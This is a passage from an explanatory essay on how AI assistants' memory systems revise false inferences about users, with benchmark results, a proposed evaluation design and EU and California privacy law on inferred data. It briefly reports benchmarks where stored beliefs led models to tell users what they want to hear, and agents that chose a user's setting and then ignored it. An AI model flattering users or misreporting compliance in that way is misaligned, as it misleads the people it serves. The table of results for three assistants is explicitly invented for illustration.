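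*n* is in ⇔ some justification (*I*, *O*) of *n* has all of *I* in and all of *O* out

Here *I* is the list of beliefs that must be in, and *O* is the list of beliefs that must be out. The second list lets the program keep a belief by default until it receives evidence against it. The table shows how this would work for the hotel.

| Belief | Must be in | Must be out | Before the user explains | After |
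|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked an expensive hotel | – | – | In | In |
| Location explains the booking | The user's explanation | – | Out | In |
| Prefers luxury | Booked an expensive hotel | Location explains the booking | In | Out |
| Has a generous holiday budget | Prefers luxury | – | In | Out |
| Should see expensive holidays | Has a generous holiday budget | – | In | Out |

When the user explains, the program marks the belief about location as in and the luxury belief as out. It then checks every belief that depended on the luxury belief, directly or indirectly. The booking stays in because it happened. If the user had also mentioned a large bonus, the budget belief would have a second justification and could stay in too.

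Doyle's program also didn't let beliefs support each other in a circle. An assistant might infer a generous budget from a taste for luxury, and later cite the budget as evidence of that taste. The program required each belief to have a chain of support that didn't pass through the belief itself, so it would drop both beliefs if they had no other support.

The method requires recorded justifications, which most memories made of plain sentences lack. A running summary is even harder to repair, since one sentence can mix several beliefs. Kay's toolkit for user models avoided much of the problem by not storing its conclusions.

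Several recent systems have returned to recording dependencies. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists StateMem, which tracks how entries depend on one another, and CUPMem, which looks for other affected entries when it revises one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of repair after a mistake has spread.

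Dependency-guided rollback repair starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and something else has identified the faulty entries. While working, the agent recorded which memories, claims and tool results it used at each step. The repair program follows these records forward from the faulty entries. It keeps any step that also has independent support, removes the faulty entries, and repeats only the affected steps that bear on the answer.

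Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults included corrupted entries, outdated entries, entries about the wrong user, and errors that arose when the agent combined memories. All methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Correct answer after repair | Error came back | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
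| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair, repeating nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

The second column of figures covers only cases that the method had repaired. The researchers asked the last question again, with only the repaired memory as history, and counted how often the answer was wrong. After rollback repair, the error came back in about a quarter of all cases and in 78.1% of cases caused by outdated entries. A correct answer straight after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the memory is sound. Repeating nearly every step made the repair last much better but took about four times the resources.

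The experiment barely tested the cleanup of derived entries. Of 143 derived entries that might have needed removing, the program found independent support for 141, and it took none out of use. Most of the repair came from deleting faulty entries and redoing the steps that had produced them.

The rules would probably also keep the holiday budget entry. The program stops using an unsupported derived entry only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier, and "Has a generous holiday budget" contains none. The test for support is also lenient. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget counts as supported if there is good evidence for the destination alone. The program preserved every true entry in this test, but its rules are better suited to correcting wrong order numbers than mistaken ideas about a person.

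Wang and colleagues describe another system, MemoRepair, that is stricter about memory. It withdraws everything derived from an invalid entry, then rebuilds what the remaining evidence supports. This seems the better default for guesses about motives, because the assistant can usually infer a true preference again and loses little by waiting. Neither system can undo what an agent has done outside its memory, so if the assistant has already paid for the expensive holiday, the user will need to cancel it.

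### Deciding whether to use an entry

All the edits described so far depend on someone noticing the mistake. An assistant could limit the damage from unnoticed mistakes by using memory only where it is relevant to the request. If it had wrongly inferred that a user likes luxury, that inference would then never affect its help with a tax form or a choice of school.

A simple way to do this is to filter memories before they reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on PersistBench, their test of irrelevant memories. With no filter, such memories influenced answers in 50% of cases on average. A filter that passed only memories at least 60% similar in meaning to the request, by a standard measure, reduced that to 0%. But the model then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. With a language model as the filter, misuse fell only from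 50% to 31%, but failures to make full use of helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

PersistBench also has 200 cases in which a stored belief or trait might lead the model to tell users what they want to hear. The median failure rate was 97.8%, although the researchers chose difficult cases and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed. The language-model filter hardly changed these results, presumably because the stored belief was usually about the subject of the question.

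Relevance is also too coarse a test. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request but should get different answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They can afford it in the first situation, but in the second the credit on their wristband covers only coffee from a self-serve urn.

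When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and both answers were suitable in only 4–18%. These figures exclude pairs in which an answer hedged between two options. Claude Opus 5 had picked the cheap coffee when given four possible replies, but in its own answer it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop. A separate relevance check would not have helped, because it marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

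In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) may have found why models are better at judging which preferences apply than at leaving out the rest when they write. They first asked models only whether each stored preference applied to a request. On tasks about formal messages, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the preferences that did not belong. When it wrote the messages, it used those preferences anyway, scoring 9.44 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 10.

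The researchers measured the model's leaning with a score computed from the probabilities it gave to the two possible decisions:

*s* = log *p*(apply) − log *p*(suppress)

A positive score means that the model leans towards applying the preference. Telling the model that it would also have to answer the request raised scores for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. The model could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, but more of the unsuitable ones scored above zero. Asking for a fixed phrase instead of an answer did not raise scores. Jang and colleagues call the upward shift an apply bias.

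It suggests an easy remedy, making the decision in a separate step. The researchers first asked each model which preferences applied, then included those decisions in a new request for the answer. Leakage fell in all 12 combinations of model and task set. Gemma's score on the formal messages fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and it followed suitable preferences as well as before. The gains were smaller on the other task sets, where scores were about 4 to 6. The Grounding Layer's check before an agent acts similarly separates the decision from the answer.

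All three studies assume that the stored preference is true, so even a perfect check would let the assistant use the luxury entry when the user asks for a restaurant or a hotel.

Leaving the mistake in memory also means that the check has to work every time. If it worked 95% of the time, independently for each answer, the chance that the false entry would affect none of 50 relevant answers would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The assistant could also derive further entries from the false one or pass it to another service. Once the user has explained about the hospital, there is no good reason to accept these risks.

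Checking an entry when it is used suits withdrawal much better. The entry about the mother's illness is still accurate when the user doesn't want to hear about it, and the assistant may need it for the next hospital visit, so editing the text would make the record worse. The assistant needs to store the condition the user set with the entry and obey it, which the models that read HabitusMem's records mostly failed to do.

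## How to test whether a stored belief has been revised

After explaining about the hospital, the user in the hotel case might test the assistant by asking, "What kind of hotels do I like?" The assistant might correctly answer that the user never wanted luxury and only needed to be near the hospital, but this doesn't show that its next list of restaurants will include the noodle bar.

The question is easier than ordinary use because it mentions hotels, so a search of memory will probably return the correction. A request for somewhere to eat on Friday has nothing to do with hotels or hospitals, and the same search might return "has a generous holiday budget" instead. Asking can also spoil later tests, because the assistant may save the exchange and add another copy of the correction to memory.

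### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

A model can work out the right answer and still act on a false memory. In an arithmetic case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memories always paired the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. The agent then received a problem that mentioned Tuesday but needed only the undoubled total, 61. It recognised that 61 was correct but answered 122.

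The researchers picked that single case as an illustration. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in October 2026. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers how users like an assistant to behave, such as how much of its reasoning it shows. At certain points, the agent must choose a setting and then follow it in its reply.

In one condition, the researchers told the agent what the user preferred. For the five settings that were hardest for agents to follow, this raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed the preference rose only from 24% to 59%. One agent selected "Hide" for its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Most of the hard cases involved preferences that went against the model's habits, such as giving long answers. For the other 25 settings, 95% of replies followed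 the preference once the agent had selected it.

A tester therefore has to look at what the assistant does. PASB, the benchmark of users' claims described earlier, tests this with a request for help in a new chat that doesn't mention the claim. The correction experiment by Liao and colleagues measured only how conclusions ranked in retrieval, not how the assistant behaved.

### Preferences that change without being restated

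*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, April 2026, revised November 2026) is one of the largest tests of whether a system revises its beliefs about a user when new evidence arrives. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations.

The users' preferences change after life events, which they mention without stating the new preference. For example, one user initially likes advice in the form of stories, but later events shift her towards step-by-step plans. The model reads the whole history and chooses which of five replies suits her best. One reply is a story, which would have been right a few months earlier. To make the changes realistic, the researchers collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks and used them to set how often life events change preferences, and by how much.

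The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. In the April version, the outdated reply made up over a third of wrong answers, about one and a half times that rate. The old preference therefore influenced the models' errors, but most of the mistakes were of other kinds.

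The 52.8% figure is also a poor measure of belief updating alone. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.3% on changed preferences and 54.8% on unchanged ones, and the average gap across models was only 2.7 points, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than the change in preferences. Ten models did worse than random guessing, which the researchers attribute to the outdated replies. But GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on unchanged preferences, where no outdated reply exists.

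A more likely cause is how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that five language models all got wrong without the user's history, so a model that picks whichever reply seems generally sensible will tend to be wrong. When they also accepted questions that only three or four of the five had missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. People also found the questions hard, and the majority vote of three annotators was right 56–64% of the time.

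In a further experiment from November 2026, two of the newest models tested did no better when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage was not the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. In the hotel case, a user who says "I never wanted luxury" supplies such a sentence, but one who only rejects a few expensive hotels leaves the model to work out what the rejections imply, which HorizonBench suggests models will often fail to do.

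Developers have since replaced the models in the April results, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 52.8% may understate what current models can do. *CAPTURE* (2026), a September paper on telling real changes in preference from planted memories, reports higher figures on the same simulated users, but it uses its own measures, so its scores are not comparable with the April results. The paper's own system scored 0.78 for revising beliefs and 0.72 for resolving contradictions, compared with 0.79 and 0.58 for a simple method that favours recent messages.

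### Penalising outdated information

Most memory tests check whether an answer includes the right facts, so an assistant can pass by giving the old fact along with the new one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Memora that also checks whether the answer leaves out facts that are no longer valid. Memora covers ten simulated users over periods of a week, a month or a quarter, and the quarterly histories average almost 2,000 conversations per user.

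Each question comes with two lists, one of things the answer must include and one of things it must not use. The score, called forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA), is

FAMA = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*))

*λ* = *N*ₐ / (*N*ₚ + *N*ₐ)

Here *P* is the share of required items that the answer includes, and *A* is the share of forbidden items that it avoids. *N*ₚ and *N*ₐ are the numbers of required and forbidden items, so the penalty is heavier when forbidden items make up more of the total.

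Suppose the travel assistant must take account of the hospital's street, the dates and an early breakfast, and must not assume that the user likes luxury. If it meets all three requirements but still picks a luxury hotel, *P* is 1, *A* is 0 and *λ* is 1/4, so it scores 0.75. If it misses the early breakfast but avoids the luxury assumption, it scores 0.67. The first answer scores higher, although the user would probably prefer the second. Anyone testing for one particular false belief should report separately whether the assistant used it.

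Memora also shows that one memory system can be better than another at remembering but worse at recommending. On one-week histories, A-Mem scored 71.8 out of 100 for remembering and 35.0 for recommending, while MemoBase scored 43.6 and 68.9. The two tasks differ in difficulty, but that cannot explain why the systems' order reverses. The researchers examined 25 poor recommendations from the best-performing system and found that 16 came from outdated memories. In one of these, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

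The average penalty for invalid information across the six memory systems also grew with time, from 18.2 points out of 300 on weekly histories to 29.5 on quarterly ones. All six used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to write their answers, so a current product would probably score higher. But *MemSyco-Bench* (July 2026) found a similar problem with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which used outdated information in 16% of cases when it could read the full conversation, 41% with Mem0, and 49% with another memory system, LightMem.

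### Finding the step that failed

If the assistant recommends an expensive restaurant after the correction, it may have failed to save the correction to memory, retrieve it or use it. A tester needs to know which step failed.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark that scores these steps separately. After each conversation, the testers compare what the system has stored with a list of what it should have stored and updated. Later they ask the system questions that depend on those entries. The table gives results for 20 simulated users with fairly long histories.

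| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Unconfirmed claims ignored | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 94% | 81% | 35% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 82% | 52% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 74% | 57% | 53% |
| Zep | – | 47% | 52% | – | 55% |
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 37% | 45% | 67% |

The systems almost never made a wrong update (about 1% or less), but they missed a great many that they should have made. Often they had not stored the original fact, so there was nothing to revise. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead should be treated with some caution.

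The column on unconfirmed claims is the closest match to the luxury entry. In these conversations, the assistant mentions something false about the user, and the user neither accepts nor denies it. The score is the share of these claims that the system does not store. MemOS, which did best at storing facts and making updates, stored more than half of them, and 71% with much longer histories. Memobase scored far better but stored little of anything. A system that stored nothing would score 100%, so the score is meaningful only alongside the share of true facts stored.

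In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to diagnose wrong answers. It checks, in order, whether the system stored any trace of the information, whether the entry kept the important details, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the answering model used it properly. On 100 examples that the researchers also graded by hand, its diagnosis was right about 98% of the time.

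One of MemFail's tasks tests whether a system remembers the conditions attached to a fact. In one case, a short essay says that a character named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and the system is then asked whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that stored "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will answer yes. In another case, a character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, and the system kept the link with motivation but lost the number. A stored belief such as "books expensive hotels only when they are near the hospital" could lose its condition in the same way.

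All four systems tested dropped or altered details when the essay spread a condition over several sentences. Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't help. Storing whole conversations avoided these losses but made it harder to retrieve several scattered facts at once.

In MemFail, models rarely failed the last check, which tests whether they used what they retrieved. But MemFail uses direct questions about the stored fact, so it would miss an assistant that answers them correctly without acting on the fact. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that agents selected a preference and then ignored it.

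### Errors that persist, return or drop out

A single check after a correction cannot show whether the correction will last. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two mistakes through the memory of an agent that plays a text game and rewrites a summary after every step. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen, and described an empty metal pot as containing an unknown substance.

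At the next step, the game showed both the kitchen and the empty pot. The agent corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates. The recorded location later became wrong again. The claim about the pot grew vague and then disappeared, without the agent ever recording that the pot was empty.

Choi and colleagues distinguish persistence, recurrence and omission. The luxury entry persists if it stays after the user's explanation. It recurs if the assistant removes it and then infers it again, perhaps when a background process rereads the old booking. It is omitted if a rewritten summary leaves it out for lack of room. The assistant's suggestions may improve after an omission, but, as with a deletion, nothing stops the assistant from making the same guess again.

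The evidence comes from one game, which involved no user and which the researchers selected afterwards. It provides useful categories but no estimate of how often each occurs. The researchers also warn that errors can disappear from a memory because it discards history, so a tester must check that true entries remain.

The timing of the check also matters, because testing only at the end can miss earlier failures. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (November 2026), a paper on robots that share information, scored a system's beliefs after each new piece of evidence. With three of the four formats tested, accuracy fell to 20–25% at the third stage, where most cases introduced the key evidence, then recovered to 62–81% at the fourth. Some cases also included weak evidence that should not have reversed the belief, which tests whether a system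 changes its beliefs too easily.

### Probes before and after a change

MemPABench applies this to an assistant's behaviour over four months. Its four simulated users have the personalities of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed so that models can't rely on what they know of the shows. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and personal life. The users seldom state their preferences and mostly show them through their reactions to what the agent does.

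Each user has 99 sessions, including five events in which something goes wrong and the user changes one preference. For instance, if the agent sends a message too early, the user may want to approve messages from then on. The researchers probe the agent just before each event and again at the end. They run every probe on a separate copy of the agent's memory and then discard the copy, so no probe can influence another.

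An agent gets credit for a change only if it chose the old setting before the event and the new one afterwards. An agent that always made the same choice would score zero, however good that choice was. The October 2026 averages across four models were:

| Memory | Correct both before and after |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| MemOS | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 14.2% |
| Search of past messages | 15.0% |
| A file of notes that the agent always reads | 25.4% |
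| Told the current preference | 98.3% |

There were only 20 changes, so small differences between systems mean little. But the last row shows that the models could choose the right setting when they had the information, and the memory systems usually failed to provide it.

In one case, a user objected to a reminder that the agent had sent unprompted, and all the memory systems stored the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder, the search of past messages returned the earlier reminder but not the objection. An assistant could similarly find the expensive booking and miss the user's explanation.

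The file of notes led the agent to apply the same setting at work and at home in 26.9% of the cases where the user wanted different ones. One user had asked it to handle personal tasks one at a time, and it did the same at work, where the user wanted related matters grouped together. Testing only in the area where the user made the correction would not reveal this error.

### What these tests leave out

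Most of these benchmarks cover facts or preferences that were once true. An assistant that passes them might still treat the luxury entry as a former preference. Its current suggestions would be fine, so the mistake would show up only if a tester asked about the user's past preferences.

The exceptions cover only part of the problem. HaluMem included claims that were never true, but the researchers wrote them into the assistant's turns and measured whether the system stored them. MirageBench measured how many attributes models invented, but did not test an explicit correction. Wang and colleagues checked whether errors recurred and whether correct entries survived, but mostly for wrong details about orders and bookings.

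Two other papers cover situations similar to the hotel case. *HABIT-Bench* (October 2026) tests whether a system can judge when repeated behaviour is enough evidence of a habit, and whether it then applies the habit properly. *Memory Has Geometry* (September 2026) proposes histories that contain both a temporary exception and a lasting change. A good system would keep the exception from affecting everything else. The hospital stay is such an exception, but neither paper describes a user correcting the assistant's explanation for one.

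### A test for stored motives

Researchers could combine parts of these benchmarks into a test for the hotel error. The test would need simulated users whose real motives the researchers know, and it would start with a failed prediction. A user books the cheapest decent hotel for a year, then books an expensive one without saying why.

The researchers would next read the assistant's memory. In some runs it will contain a guess about luxury, and in others only the booking. The share of runs with a guess is worth reporting. But those runs may differ from the others in other ways, so the researchers should also add the luxury entry to some copies of the memory, chosen at random, and leave it out of the rest.

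The test needs four groups:

| Group | Real reason for the booking | Luxury entry in memory | What the user says later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Near the hospital | Yes, and false | "I never wanted luxury, I just needed to be near the hospital" |
| Uncorrected | Near the hospital | Yes, and false | Nothing about the hotel |
| No false entry | Near the hospital | No | The same as the corrected group |
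| True preference | More comfort | Yes, and true | "It was handy for the hospital, too" |

The uncorrected group shows how much harm the false entry does if nobody objects. The group with no false entry shows how the assistant would behave without it, and its users make the same remark because the remark alone could lead the assistant to suggest cheaper options. The users who do like comfort mention the hospital without denying that preference, so a careful assistant should keep its entry. A matching group that doesn't mention the hospital would show how the assistant treats these users without the remark.

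In a second version, the user corrects the assistant only indirectly, rejecting a hotel with "Too far from the hospital, the cheap place next door is fine." This is weaker evidence, because someone who likes luxury might say it on a difficult trip. The researchers should decide beforehand how much one such remark ought to change the assistant's belief, then have the user make similar remarks on several trips. The assistant may just be cautious if it ignores the first remark, but if it is still ignoring them by the sixth, it is explaining the evidence away.

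After the correction, the researchers would probe separate copies of the assistant in five ways:

- Ask what kind of hotels the user likes.
- Ask whether the user's taste in hotels has ever changed.
- Request a hotel in a city with no hospital to visit.
- Request a restaurant, or a present for the user's partner.
- Repeat the restaurant request a month and many unrelated conversations later.

The second question shows whether the assistant recorded that its earlier guess was wrong or that the user's motives changed. The restaurant request checks whether entries derived from the luxury guess were also revised. The delay gives any background process time to rewrite the summary, and perhaps to retrieve the old booking again.

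For each request, the researchers would count how often the assistant's first recommendation is expensive. Let *F* be that share in the uncorrected group, *C* in the corrected group and *N* in the group with no false entry. The influence that remains after the correction is

*R* = (*C* − *N*) / (*F* − *N*)

A value of 0 means the correction removed the entry's whole effect, and 1 means it changed nothing. A negative value means the assistant overcorrected and now offers fewer expensive options than it would with a clean memory. The score is meaningful only if *F* is clearly larger than *N*, since otherwise the entry had no effect to remove.

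Overcorrection also needs its own score, from the users whose entry was right:

*O* = *T* − *T*′

Here *T* is the share of expensive hotels when these users say nothing, and *T*′ is the share after they mention the hospital.

### Invented results for three assistants

The following numbers are invented to show how the scores work. Each group has 1,000 runs. For all three assistants, the group with no false entry gets expensive hotels 30% of the time and expensive restaurants 30%. The uncorrected group gets expensive hotels 80% of the time and expensive restaurants 70%.

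| Invented result | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says what hotels the user likes | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Says the user used to prefer luxury | 45% | 2% | 4% |
| Expensive hotel after correction | 35% | 20% | 32% |
| Remaining influence on hotels (*R*) | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Expensive restaurant after correction | 62% | 26% | 34% |
| Remaining influence on restaurants (*R*) | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
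| Expensive restaurant a month later | 66% | 26% | 36% |
| Remaining influence a month later (*R*) | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Overcorrection (*O*) | 2 points | 45 points | 3 points |

Assistant A does best on the direct question and is nearly right about hotels. But its restaurant score is (62 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.80, so most of the false entry's effect outside hotels remains. It has probably added the correction but left "has a generous holiday budget" unchanged. It also often treats the mistake as a preference the user used to have.

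Assistant B seems to delete anything about spending as soon as the user mentions the hospital. It no longer acts on the false entry, but users who really like comfort lose most of the benefit of having said so. A test without those users would have ranked Assistant B above Assistant C on restaurants.

Assistant C is the best of the three. With 1,000 runs in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two of these shares is about 4 points, so its 34% for restaurants is not clearly different from the clean 30%, but its 36% a month later is. The researchers should read its memory in those later runs to see whether the luxury entry had returned or a derived entry had survived. With only 100 runs per group, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to detect the 6-point difference.

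The runs should use more than one story, because a system could do well when the true reason involves a hospital and still fail when an employer chose the hotel. Researchers could write 50 stories with different true reasons and run each 20 times. Runs of the same story will resemble each other, so the true margin of error would be somewhat wider than 4 points.

The test would be feasible but would require a lot of computation. Running five probes 1,000 times each in four groups makes 20,000 probe runs, not counting the silent copies and the version with implied corrections. MemPABench's probes took less than five minutes each. At that rate, the 20,000 runs would take up to about 1,700 hours in total, although many copies can run at once.

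Commercial assistants are harder to test because outsiders cannot copy their memory or see all of it. Researchers could open many accounts and give them the same history. They could also type the luxury entry into Claude's memory files or Gemini's summary, but the assistant might then treat it as something the user said and be less likely to revise it than an inference of its own. It would be better to wait for the assistant to make the mistake itself, and to judge whether it has revised the belief mainly by what it recommends afterwards.

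## What privacy requires of inferred beliefs

Researchers can keep every booking, guess and revision for a simulated user, but a company that did the same for real users would hold a detailed history of their trips, relatives and changes of mind. Privacy law limits how much of this a company may keep and gives people rights to challenge false entries. A user can invoke those rights against an entry such as "the user now prefers luxury travel" only if a guess about someone counts as their personal data.

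### Is a guess about a user the user's data?

In the European Union, an assistant's inference about a user's motives is almost certainly personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the Court of Justice of the EU interprets that definition broadly. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his marked script. The Court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It held that opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition is almost the same.

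Any one of those links would be enough, and the luxury entry has all three. It describes the user, the assistant stored it to personalise its help, and it affects which restaurants the user sees.

An earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), is less helpful to users. Applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands had asked to see internal notes in which officials analysed their cases. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The analysis concerned how the authority applied the law, and applicants could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

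A company could argue that an assistant's guess is a similar piece of analysis. That argument seems weak for the luxury entry, because the user can check its claim about them better than anyone else can. It is stronger for a log of why the assistant ranked one restaurant above another. Users might therefore have a right to see the entry but not the reasoning that led the assistant to leave out the noodle bar because of it.

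Users have obtained their memory entries through access requests. Dash and colleagues studied entries obtained this way and found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. In *YS*, the Court accepted a summary in place of the original document, provided the summary was full and clear enough for the person to check the data. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and a summary that does so would not be enough by itself.

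California's main privacy law, the CCPA, explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of such things as a person's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's article on AI memory, gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend. The assistant might conclude that the user no longer has the allergy. The article treats this as a legal accuracy problem under the GDPR and also under the CCPA, which gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate personal information.

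The CCPA's right to delete is narrower. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that its own guesses aren't covered. A Californian may have a stronger right to correct the luxury entry than to delete it.

### When a guess is inaccurate

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to fix or erase inaccurate data without waiting for a complaint. This duty also covers inferences about a user, such as "has a generous holiday budget", because they are themselves personal data.

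In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice of the EU judged accuracy by the purpose of the record. A wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because its purpose is to show what the candidate knew. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought, or if someone had mixed up the exam scripts.

A company could therefore defend the entry as an accurate record of the assistant's conclusion that the user wanted luxury. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar approach to opinions in *Use accurate personal information*. Under its guidance, a recorded opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate because someone disagrees with it, or even because it later proves wrong.

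The defence fits the luxury entry badly because the entry is worded as a fact and is meant to predict what the user wants. The Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Data Protection Principles* gives the example of a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis. The record stays accurate if it shows what the doctor believed at the time. The entry "the user now prefers luxury travel" was false from the start, but it would have stayed accurate if it had read "Guessed from one booking on 3 March that the user wanted luxury". Labelling guesses therefore has a legal benefit as well as a practical one. In a checklist, the ICO asks organisations to identify opinions clearly and, where appropriate, whose they are.

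Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, go further and argue that the accuracy principle applies to opinions themselves. The IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* sets out the argument that an opinion combines facts with a way of interpreting them, and that either can be unreliable. A doctor and a layperson may see the same symptoms, but people trust the doctor's interpretation more. In the hotel case, the booking is genuine, and the fault is in treating one expensive stay as evidence of a lasting taste. On this argument, the company could have known that the entry was unreliable before the user said anything.

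Correction, change and withdrawal also rely on different parts of the GDPR:

| What the user says | What is wrong with the entry | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I never wanted luxury" | It was never true | Right to rectification, or erasure |
| "My mother is home now" | It is out of date | Duty to keep data up to date, and not to keep it longer than necessary |
| "Don't bring up the hospital" | Nothing, but the user doesn't want it used | Right to object or to withdraw consent, depending on the company's legal basis |

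The GDPR gives users a right to object to the processing of their data, but a company can refuse if it shows compelling legitimate grounds, a term the GDPR does not define. The company cannot refuse if the purpose is direct marketing.

### Should companies have to justify their inferences?

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), call inferences "economy class" personal data. They argue that the law gives people some control over the information a company collects but very little over what it concludes. A company can cite trade secrets to limit access to its inferences, or its own interests to refuse to delete them. Wachter and Mittelstadt also read the European Court of Justice's rulings as meaning that people can't use data protection law to overturn an assessment, even a wrong one, and must use whatever appeal procedure exists. There is usually a procedure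 for appealing exam results, but none for challenging a guess about someone's taste in hotels.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference and supply more information, but the company could still keep its view. Germany once had a similar rule requiring credit scoring to use sound methods and relevant data.

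The luxury entry might not qualify. It is hard to verify, but Wachter and Mittelstadt use "important decisions" to mean those with legal or similarly significant effects, and a restaurant list has no such effects. The entry could qualify if the company used it to set prices. A guess that the user's mother is seriously ill would qualify much more easily, because it is invasive whatever the company does with it.

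The most useful part of the proposal for assistants is probably the check before launch, which would make a company show how often its system misreads users' motives. The company could then fix the method for everyone. A right to challenge a wrong guess afterwards would help few users, because they rarely notice one.

Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, argue against Wachter and Mittelstadt that the existing right to rectification covers all personal data, including inferences. In their view, *Nowak* and *YS* set limits for special situations, since nobody should be able to rewrite their exam answers afterwards. They also doubt that the new right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would solve the problem of verifying predictions, because a company could easily claim that its methods were reliable.

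Häuselmann and Custers agree that rectification works badly for inferences. Nobody can check a prediction until the event it predicts is due, and people can't challenge an inference they don't know about. Anyone asking for rectification also has to prove their case, and courts have tended to want objectively verifiable evidence. Only the person who has an emotion can verify it, so their own statement may not meet that standard.

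Users may have to disclose private facts to correct a mistaken inference about their motives. If an assistant wrongly infers that a user wanted luxury, for example, the user can deny it but can't prove it. The best evidence might be a letter from a hospital, which would reveal their mother's illness.

The Court of Justice has since limited the evidence an organisation can demand before correcting a record. In *Deldits* (March 2025), Hungarian authorities had registered a transgender man as female. The Court held that they could ask for reasonably necessary evidence but could not require proof of surgery. A user's word should be enough to correct a restaurant preference, since the company loses almost nothing by believing it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already let users correct entries without proof.

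*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", on which someone who waives their right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from it. This principle would undercut much of this debate, because a user who shared a hotel booking could not object on privacy grounds to what the assistant inferred from it. The user could still object that the inference was wrong, and the GDPR protects inferences separately from the data behind them.

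### An entry about someone else's illness

The entry "The user needs hotels near the hospital where their mother is having treatment" is true and useful, but it is harder to justify legally than the luxury entry. It is the mother's personal data as well as the user's, because the Court noted in *Nowak* that the same information can relate to several people. The mother may never have used the assistant and may not know the entry exists.

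Health information is also a special category of data under the GDPR, so companies need a specific exception, such as explicit consent, to process it. The user can consent for themselves, but probably not for their mother.

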